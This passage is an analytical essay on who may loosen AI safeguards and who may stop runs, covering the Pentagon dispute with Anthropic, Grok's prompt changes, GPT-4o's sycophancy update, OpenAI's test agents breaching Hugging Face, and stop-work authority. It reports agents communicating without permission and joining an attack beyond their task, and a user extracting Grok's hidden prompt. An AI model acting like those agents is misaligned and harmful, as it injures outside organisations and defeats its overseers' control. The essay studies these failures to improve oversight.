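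The department responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the label blocks contractors from using the company's models on defence contracts. CGTN (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received the label before.

Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". There is a serious argument for this view, which was the government's. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander can't easily plan an operation around a supplier's idea of what counts as surveillance. A company can also rewrite its usage policy at any time.

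Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Its lawyer said that a department that dislikes the terms can simply buy another model, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was legally required to try less intrusive measures first, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

An agreement permitting "all lawful purposes" would also let the department change many of the practical limits on Claude without asking Anthropic. For example, Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them, and the department can waive some of the directive's requirements or rewrite it. Anthropic's two exclusions would have remained until both sides agreed to change them.

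The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, which led to two separate cases (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* quotes her court as calling the move "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". Her order still allowed the Pentagon to buy from another supplier.

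On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did agree that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). At a later hearing, the court sounded sceptical of Anthropic's arguments, Bloomberg reported.

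The judges in both cases are deciding whether the government may use these particular powers against a supplier that refuses its terms. They don't have to decide who should set limits on military AI. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the department can buy from a company with fewer restrictions. If Anthropic loses, other suppliers will know that they could also lose business with defence contractors if they insist on a safety setting.

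A federal judge ruled for Anthropic again in August and blocked the blacklisting. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the separate case in Washington was still pending at the end of that month. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The department issued two designations, so a ruling against one does not by itself remove the other.

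## Changes to public chatbots that went wrong: Grok and GPT-4o

Most laws on changing an AI system let the company decide which employee may loosen a safety setting. In 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each released changes that they withdrew within days. Both companies then publicly explained what had gone wrong.

### Grok, February 2025: a line about Musk and Trump

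Grok replies to posts on X, the social network owned by xAI's founder, Elon Musk. xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and users soon shared answers in which it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. An xAI employee then added an instruction to the system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

A user found the line by asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and telling it to print its instructions, according to eWeek. Grok 3 was only about a week old, so the line can't have affected it for longer. xAI removed the line after users complained.

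xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave two explanations. He wrote that the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that code reviewers had missed it. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) adds that the change went live as part of a larger update. Both explanations could be true if the employee consulted nobody about the idea and a reviewer then skimmed the update, but they point to different faults. VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review.

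Babuschkin did not name the employee, but described them as a recent arrival from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". This put the blame on a subordinate, much as participants did in the delegation experiments. But that same week, xAI had stopped Grok from saying that Trump deserved the death penalty by adding a line to the prompt, so a newcomer could easily have concluded that this was how the company dealt with embarrassing answers.

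Babuschkin announced no new controls in the posts that Nolan quoted. He said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was "working as it should", because users could read the prompt and report problems. Users did find this problem quickly, but the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, as The Decoder pointed out, so they had to persuade Grok to reveal it.

In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest source of misinformation. Two versions of Grok gave the same cautious answer however the reporter worded the question, which suggested a deliberate change. If so, xAI may have objected more to how the employee had acted than to the result.

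### Grok, May 2025: a change that avoided review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

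The next day, xAI said it had reversed the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had "circumvented" its code review for prompts. Reviewers therefore had no chance to stop the change, whereas in February, by one account, they had seen a bad line and failed to catch the problem. xAI had a review process but could not reliably keep unreviewed text out of the live system. The company did not identify the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review.

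xAI promised three improvements. It would publish Grok's system prompts and a log of changes to them on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### Grok, July 2025: the company's own update

In early July, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, who blamed this change for a rightward shift in Grok's answers. Hansen dated the change to Monday 7 July, while Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive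 things on X?*, placed it over the preceding holiday weekend.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a separate change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some of the code behind Grok, which restored old instructions it had meant to retire. These included a line describing Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and a direction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI's engineers concluded that these lines made Grok echo any extremist views already in a thread.

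The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so it left Grok running for at least about three more hours. Its statement blamed old code and did not identify anyone who had approved the update.

Afterwards, xAI deleted the old instructions, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The new prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. A week later, xAI adjusted the prompt for its newer Grok 4 model, which had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) linked to the published edit.

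Publishing the prompt probably helped more than xAI's other May promises, because outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims and argue about its effects. But by xAI's account, the lines that caused the problem came from elsewhere in the code, so people who read only the published prompt would not have known about them. The extra checks were meant for employees who avoid review, and xAI did not claim that anyone had avoided it in July, so the checks could have worked perfectly without preventing the incident.

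The monitoring team had the best chance of limiting the harm, since the update went live at night. The team may not have been ready after eight weeks, may have missed the early replies, or may have seen them but had no authority to switch Grok off. We can't tell which from xAI's statement. Only the last would be a fault in how the company delegated authority, and a company can prevent it by giving the people who monitor a system the authority to stop it.

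### Grok's image editing, December 2025 onwards

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let X users alter any picture on the platform. Some used it to remove people's clothes without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă" oameni*, which relays a report by the news agency AFP. The victims included children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

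Adding the button changed what Grok was permitted to do, so a new review of its filters would have been reasonable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and before they add features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have covered it, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service.

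Public complaints exposed the problem. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X responded in early January by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The users who made these images deserve blame, but somebody at xAI also decided which edits Grok would refuse. Ofcom, the British regulator investigating X, has not publicly identified that person.

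Ofcom opened its investigation in January 2026 and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

The investigation has already led to some changes. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this. The Grok app now blocks pornographic content for users with British internet addresses, although Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* notes that a VPN, which disguises a user's location, gets around the block.

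The European Commission's separate investigation was still open in early December 2026, almost a year after the button appeared. By then, an EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent had taken effect. The ban gives regulators a clearer rule for future cases, but nobody has yet established how this feature came to be released.

### GPT-4o, April 2025: an update that flattered users

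On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several training changes, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

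Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the many tests the update had been through. Staff ran automated tests of ability and behaviour. Experts talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

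None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though the company's own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model with such different goals from the ones the company wanted.

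OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it didn't mention the expert testers. In a second explanation three days later, OpenAI disclosed that some testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members thought the update was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. Employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if that discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the people best placed to spot the problem had discussed it where nobody was required to respond.

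OpenAI wrote that it "decided to launch the model" because the users who tried it had responded well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper identifies who gave final approval.

OpenAI had some reason to launch the new version, but the expert testers' doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested. The measurements were good, users in the A/B test liked the new version, and only a few experts felt a vague unease. If every such feeling could stop a launch, a handful of employees would decide what hundreds of millions of people may use. However, the A/B test was weak evidence on whether the model flattered users, because OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked and then checked whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both, and the expert testers were the only ones in the process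 assessing something else.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had failed. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the faulty update for roughly four days.

A rollback restores the version a company last approved, so it helps only if that version was safe. The late March update that OpenAI went back to had problems too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, some of which have led to lawsuits. The April update was in use too briefly to explain most of these cases.

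OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The rule on blocking a launch addresses the mistake directly, but the explanation does not specify how strong a doubt must be or who may overrule it. Those people are also still under pressure. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year-end. That target gives an executive a reason to find a tester's doubts unconvincing.

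### Matching the remedy to the failure

The person who changed Grok's prompt in May acted without authority. Someone apparently had the authority to make the July update, but nobody examined it closely enough to notice the old instructions. OpenAI examined its GPT-4o update at length and approved it despite a warning. A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent the others.

| Remedy | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
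|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects any prompt edit that a second person hasn't approved | Would have stopped it, unless someone could bypass the software | No help if a second person had approved the update | No help, because OpenAI had approved the update |
| Staff test the complete prompt on hostile posts before release | No help, because the edit avoided review | Would probably have caught it | No help, because the fault came from training |
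| Expert testers can block a launch | No help, because they would not have seen the edit | Would help only if they tried hostile threads | Would probably have delayed it |
| The company publishes its prompts | Might have helped users find the cause | Revealed only part of the instructions | No help, because the fault came from training |

Software that requires a second approval has to apply to everyone, including founders and whoever is on duty overnight. An emergency bypass is reasonable if using it immediately alerts other people. The software can't stop a senior manager from telling the second person to approve a change, or stop that person from approving it without reading it. Reviewers' inattention may have been the problem in February, depending on which of Babuschkin's explanations was more accurate.

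Requiring more people to approve a change like the July update would add little. An instruction to be engaging looks harmless, and a reviewer may not have seen it if the update only reactivated text that was already in the code. xAI needed to test the full set of instructions Grok would receive, using threads that already contained abuse. It could also have applied the update to only 1% of replies for the first few hours. If Grok normally posted 100,000 replies in that time, about 1,000 would have come from the faulty version, enough to reveal a common problem while sparing most users.

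OpenAI had to decide how to weigh a warning against good results. A company could let a tester's doubt trigger a short delay, during which staff work out what seems wrong and measure it. Anyone who still wants to launch would then have to explain in writing why the doubt was mistaken. This avoids giving every tester a veto, which would let one cautious person hold up everything. For GPT-4o, a week's delay would have done little harm, because nobody urgently needed a friendlier chatbot. The decision should also go to someone who isn't responsible for increasing usage. In the case of the over-cautious assistant, if a tester finds the answers at a threshold of 0.7 too helpful to attackers, the head of safety should answer her, not the product manager who wanted the change.

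The image-editing button is harder to classify. xAI needed a better way to handle warnings if someone warned it about the button, and better tests if nobody did.

### What the companies' accounts leave open

A company that explains its own failure can choose what to include. OpenAI left its testers' doubts out of its 29 April account and included them on 2 May, so anyone who read only the first account would have thought nobody had noticed a problem. The newspaper's interviews added some of the missing details, but employees who lost an internal argument may remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

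Outsiders also can't tell from xAI's statements what senior people wanted. Babuschkin may have been right that Musk had nothing to do with the February change, but he worked for Musk and the public had only his word for it. xAI also described the May change as "unauthorized". The person who made it might have defied their superiors, or might have guessed at what a superior would like. The agents in the hiring experiment made that kind of guess without any instructions to be selfish.

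The cause of the July posts is uncertain for a similar reason. xAI blamed the old instructions based on its own experiments, and it had an interest in the result. Musk had publicly praised an update to Grok a few days earlier, so blaming forgotten code was less embarrassing than blaming a policy he had promoted. xAI kept the line about politically incorrect claims, perhaps because its tests suggested it hadn't caused the posts, or perhaps because xAI wanted to keep it anyway.

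A log made at the time would resolve some of these questions, if it recorded who proposed each change, who approved it and what warnings they had. Outside researchers can also test a chatbot's behaviour, but only if they know when the company has changed it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which measured how chatbots respond over long conversations, tested the same developer access point twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

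## Safeguards lowered for testing, and the power to stop

The Grok and GPT-4o failures came from changes to products that anyone could use. Developers also change the settings on private copies of a model, and they deliberately loosen them to test for dangerous abilities. A tester can't learn whether a model is able to break into a computer if it refuses to try.

Suppose the company with the over-cautious assistant wants to know how much the assistant would help an attacker who got past its classifier. Its testers set up a private copy, switch off the classifier, make the copy refuse less often and add a tool for running code. Nobody asked the formal reviewers about this copy, and its safeguards are now far weaker than any the product manager requested on day 20.

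### Why a release review can miss a test

Testing comes before the release review because reviewers need the results to make their decision, and some models never reach a release review. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but only a model with Critical capability needs them during development, regardless of the company's plans for it. The framework therefore may not require anyone to approve the test conditions for a less capable model that the company does not intend to release.

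Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards but not others. Refusals and blocking filters hide what a model can do, so a test of its full ability has to run without them. Monitoring can stay on, because observing the model doesn't change its score unless someone stops the run.

It is harder to decide whether a test should include the system prompt. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these additions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a tester who adds the instructions is partly measuring the product, and an attacker who obtained the model alone wouldn't use them. A company might reasonably leave them out and monitor the test more closely to compensate.

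### Who decided what before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were less likely to refuse cyber requests and ran without the classifiers that protect its products. It had left its deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

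Monitoring was also off during the test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges this gap. Constantin reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. But OpenAI was running the test to find that out, so it had based the level of monitoring on a guess about the result.

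People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the breach. According to the company's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents (models working through tasks with tools) communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again communicating. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

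After an outage and another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Other people in the company had seen agents communicating, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand that this had happened or why it mattered. Agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company "missed and failed to act on" warnings. Missing a warning and failing to act on one need different remedies. On 27 June, responders found the activity and judged it tolerable, so a better detector would not have helped. On 7 July, the evaluations restarted without the leaders knowing what colleagues had observed in May. A rule that whoever approves a restart must first ask the other teams what they have seen might have revealed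 that observation.

OpenAI also took longer to stop everything than to decide to stop. It began halting ExploitGym runs after an alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Someone with the authority to stop all models needs a complete list of them to use that authority fully.

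### What the reports leave unsaid about approval

OpenAI's accounts show that the company chose the test conditions deliberately and explain why. Neither its July disclosure nor its August summary identifies the person who approved them. The technical report says the configuration could vary by dataset or workload, which suggests that decisions were spread among the people who set up each job. It names the company's Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs, which came after the breach.

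Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI, without taking payment, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, many of them after recognising that it was outside their task. This is strong evidence about the models' behaviour, but it doesn't establish which employee had authorised what.

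OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluations had resumed on 7 July, ten days after on-call staff advised against a stop. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and the company could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

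METR has since called for root cause investigations with the power to interview staff, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Interviews would matter a great deal for questions of authority, because a transcript can show what a model did but not whether the on-call staff thought they were allowed to stop it.

OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for incidents, including who may pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. Those decisions come after something has gone wrong, so a company also needs a rule for who may lower safeguards for a test. It could require a waiver for each such test, with a named approver, a list of what is switched off, a reason for each item and an expiry date. Requiring a written reason would have been useful in July, when the monitoring was switched off although the test's purpose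 gave no reason to do so.

### Anthropic's tests and outside contractors

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Axios reported that Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI's disclosure.

A misconfiguration raises a different problem of authority because nobody decided to accept the risk. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to run its models without certain safeguards, so someone can in principle defend or regret that choice. Requiring a senior signature would not help with a misconfiguration if the signer approved the intended settings but the system ran with others. Someone has to check the live environment before the test starts, just as xAI needed to check the full instructions Grok received in July 2025.

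Responsibility is harder to place when an outside company runs the test. The developer usually knows which safeguards it has removed from the model, while the contractor knows what its test network connects to. Each can do its own part correctly and assume that the other has dealt with the danger. For example, a developer might supply a model without refusals because it believes the contractor's network is sealed, while the contractor leaves one connection open because it believes the model will refuse to attack third parties. Together, these decisions create a danger that neither company has knowingly approved.

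A contract can make the developer accountable for the lowered safeguards and the contractor accountable for the network. Each should show the other its evidence before the test starts. Either should be able to stop the test alone, but they should restart it only together, because neither can see the whole risk.

In August, Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In a 31 August post, however, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures are similar in kind to OpenAI's, but they are not a standing rule like the one OpenAI announced that month, which sets a deadline for responders.

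### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Under OpenAI's August rule, automated monitors look for activity such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

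The rule makes stopping the default. On 27 June, the on-call staff apparently decided that the evidence didn't justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop unless they could show that nothing was wrong, and they couldn't have shown that because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. The rule might still have failed if the monitors had given the alert a lower priority, since the deadline applies only to the most serious alerts.

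Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the teams must pause immediately once the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI's own wording, "expected to pause", is a little softer. The posts don't specify what happens if the research team believes the alert is false and the security team doesn't. The word "conclusively" implies that the security team should prevail, and the company should state this explicitly because the research team loses the most from a pause.

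### The September run

A real incident tested the rule within five weeks, on 20 September, when staff took about two and a half hours to shut down the training run by hand. According to Business Today, monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If the 30-minute deadline applied, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach.

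OpenAI attributed the staff's confusion to the run, which "did not stop automatically as expected", according to NDTV. Staff had apparently come to rely on the automatic stop, so when it failed, they thought the run might be allowed to continue. A company that automates stopping should therefore tell its staff what to do when the automatic stop fails. The safest instruction is that anyone who sees a serious alert while a run is still going should stop the run by hand and investigate the automation afterwards.

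OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of the company's November account by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The halt was the company's second in three months.

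Control Room, the central service OpenAI announced in November, removes some of the earlier obstacles. According to CIOL, a researcher or a monitoring system can order it to end a job. The research program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, so the stop doesn't depend on the code each team writes for its experiments. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which could help catch cases like the version that staff found only on 29 July.

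### Who may restart, and on what evidence

A company can delegate the power to stop a run more easily than the power to restart it. A mistaken stop wastes time and computing, but others can correct it, whereas a mistaken restart may repeat the incident, as happened in OpenAI's evaluations after 7 July. The person who knows the most about a run also tends to be the one who wants it to continue, so a company can't leave the decision to whoever is best informed.

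After the July breach, OpenAI restarted its research one workload at a time, giving priority to safety research. Each workload had to meet new requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring. For its largest planned training run, the company wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended, which it first gathered from smaller runs. These conditions are much better than a general assurance that engineers have fixed the fault. OpenAI's August posts don't name the person who decides whether a workload has met these conditions, although the company promised clearer rules on who can "approve restarting" a run.

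According to Raj, by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. Approval is now required before testing as well as before release. The safety case could also provide a standard for restarting stopped jobs, if reviewers withdraw it whenever an incident proves one of its assumptions wrong. Otherwise, after Control Room ends a job, the researcher might register the same experiment as a new job and rely on the old approval.

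### The andon cord and stop-work authority

Factories have delegated the power to stop work for much longer. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls the andon cord or presses an equivalent button. A light comes on and the team leader walks over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, then stops unless the leader has dealt with the fault and cancelled the call.

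OpenAI's rule works much the same way, since the activity stops unless someone shows that it can safely continue. However, Toyota's leader has perhaps a minute, and a low-ranking worker can start the clock on suspicion alone. OpenAI's 30-minute clock starts when an automated monitor pages the teams. An employee who feels uneasy about a run, as some GPT-4o testers did about that model, would need a way to start the same clock.

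Giving workers a cord doesn't ensure that they will use it. General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982 after years of absenteeism and poor quality. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984, rehired many of the same workers and expected them to pull the cord for help when they saw a fault. They did, and the plant's quality soon came close to that of Toyota's factories in Japan. The new managers also changed training, teamwork and job security, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the case suggests that workers' willingness to pull it depends a lot on how managers treat those who do.

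Hazardous industries have a similar arrangement called stop-work authority. American rules for offshore oil and gas give everyone on a facility the right to stop, without reprisal, work that poses an imminent danger. Anyone told to stop must do so at once. Only the person with ultimate authority on the facility may restart the work, after determining that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

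| System | Who may stop | What happens by default | Who may restart | Evidence for a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August rule | The safety, security and research teams | They pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Not stated | The workload meets the new security and monitoring requirements |
| OpenAI's Control Room | A researcher or a monitoring system | Output stops if the service fails | Not stated | New jobs with agents need an approved safety case |
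| Toyota's assembly line | Any worker on the line can start the process | The line stops at the end of the workstation | The team leader | The fault is under control |
| American offshore work | Anyone on the facility | Work continues until someone objects | The person with ultimate authority | Written decision that the danger has passed |

Accidents show why people with the power to stop an operation sometimes don't use it. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the pipelines they shared with it. The manager of one, Claymore, had the authority to shut down production, but he delayed while he tried to reach his superiors on shore. He evidently did not see an expensive shutdown as his own decision.

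On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, workers also had the right to stop a job. When a pressure test on the well gave an abnormal result, the people in charge accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. Eleven workers died in the blowout. This case more closely resembles OpenAI's position on 27 June, because OpenAI's responders also had the information but misjudged what it meant. A right to stop does little good when people make that mistake. A rule that work stops until someone has explained the abnormal result might help, provided that other people test the explanation.

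A worker who stops a job early may prevent an accident that nobody hears about, so these cases can't show how often stop authority works. The number of stops isn't a reliable measure either, since a high number could mean alert workers or bad equipment.

### False stops and late stops

OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors, which is the computing a model uses to produce output. If a run needs 1,000 chips for inference, monitoring needs about 200 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this overhead applies only to the training and tests under the new rules and to all use of the Astra model.

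Pauses are expensive too. If chips stand idle during an 11-day halt, the company loses as much computing as it would use to monitor the same chips for 55 days. In practice, it can use some of the chips for other work, but researchers also lose time, and OpenAI described the delays to its research as a great cost.

OpenAI replayed the July incident to test its new monitoring. Business Today reported that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out of their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the teams had then used their full 30 minutes, they would have stopped the agents with more than a day to spare. This result deserves some caution because OpenAI had used what it knew about the July incident to improve its monitors. The September alert is better evidence of the monitors' speed, because it came within 15 minutes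 in an incident that nobody had rehearsed. Staff still took hours to act on it.

Suppose an alert has probability p of being real, a false stop does harm F, and stopping too late does extra harm L. Pausing is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)F, or equivalently if p > F/(F + L). If L is 100 times F, responders should pause whenever the chance of real trouble is above about 1%.

At that threshold, roughly 99 out of 100 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. That is the right policy given these numbers, but it would be hard to sustain. Engineers who are paged every few nights and never find anything will start to clear alerts after a glance, and a manager with a late project will ask why they keep stopping it. A company can watch for hasty clearing by recording how long engineers take to clear each alert and having someone else recheck a sample.

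A developer can also make false stops less disruptive. If every pause leads to days of review, the people on call will hesitate to stop a run, even when the rule clearly requires it. They will hesitate less if a run can resume from where it left off within an hour, once a second person from outside the research team has confirmed that the alert was false. The developer can then reserve the long halt and the new safety case for alerts that prove real or that nobody can explain.

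## Boeing, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: what investigators and courts found

The outside investigators of OpenAI's July breach worked within limits the company had set. Regulators, congressional committees and courts can demand documents and testimony, and they have examined three changes made by companies outside AI. Boeing strengthened a flight-control function after its early safety assessment, the broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of computers at once.

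### How Boeing's MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the plane flew at a steep angle, these engines tended to push the nose up too far. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS helped the MAX handle like earlier 737s, which mattered because Boeing had promised airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training.

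In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, the figure Boeing used in its early safety assessment. It activated only if both a sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air and a measurement of acceleration indicated trouble. In early 2016, test flights showed that the plane needed MCAS at low speed too. A tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the acceleration condition, so a single faulty sensor could now activate MCAS.

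MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, the system reset, and it could push the nose down again seconds later if the sensor was still wrong. The tail could tilt just under five degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full activations could use up its whole range if nobody countered them, compared with about eight at the old limit. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues in its review of the plane.

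A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

### Who could call the change minor

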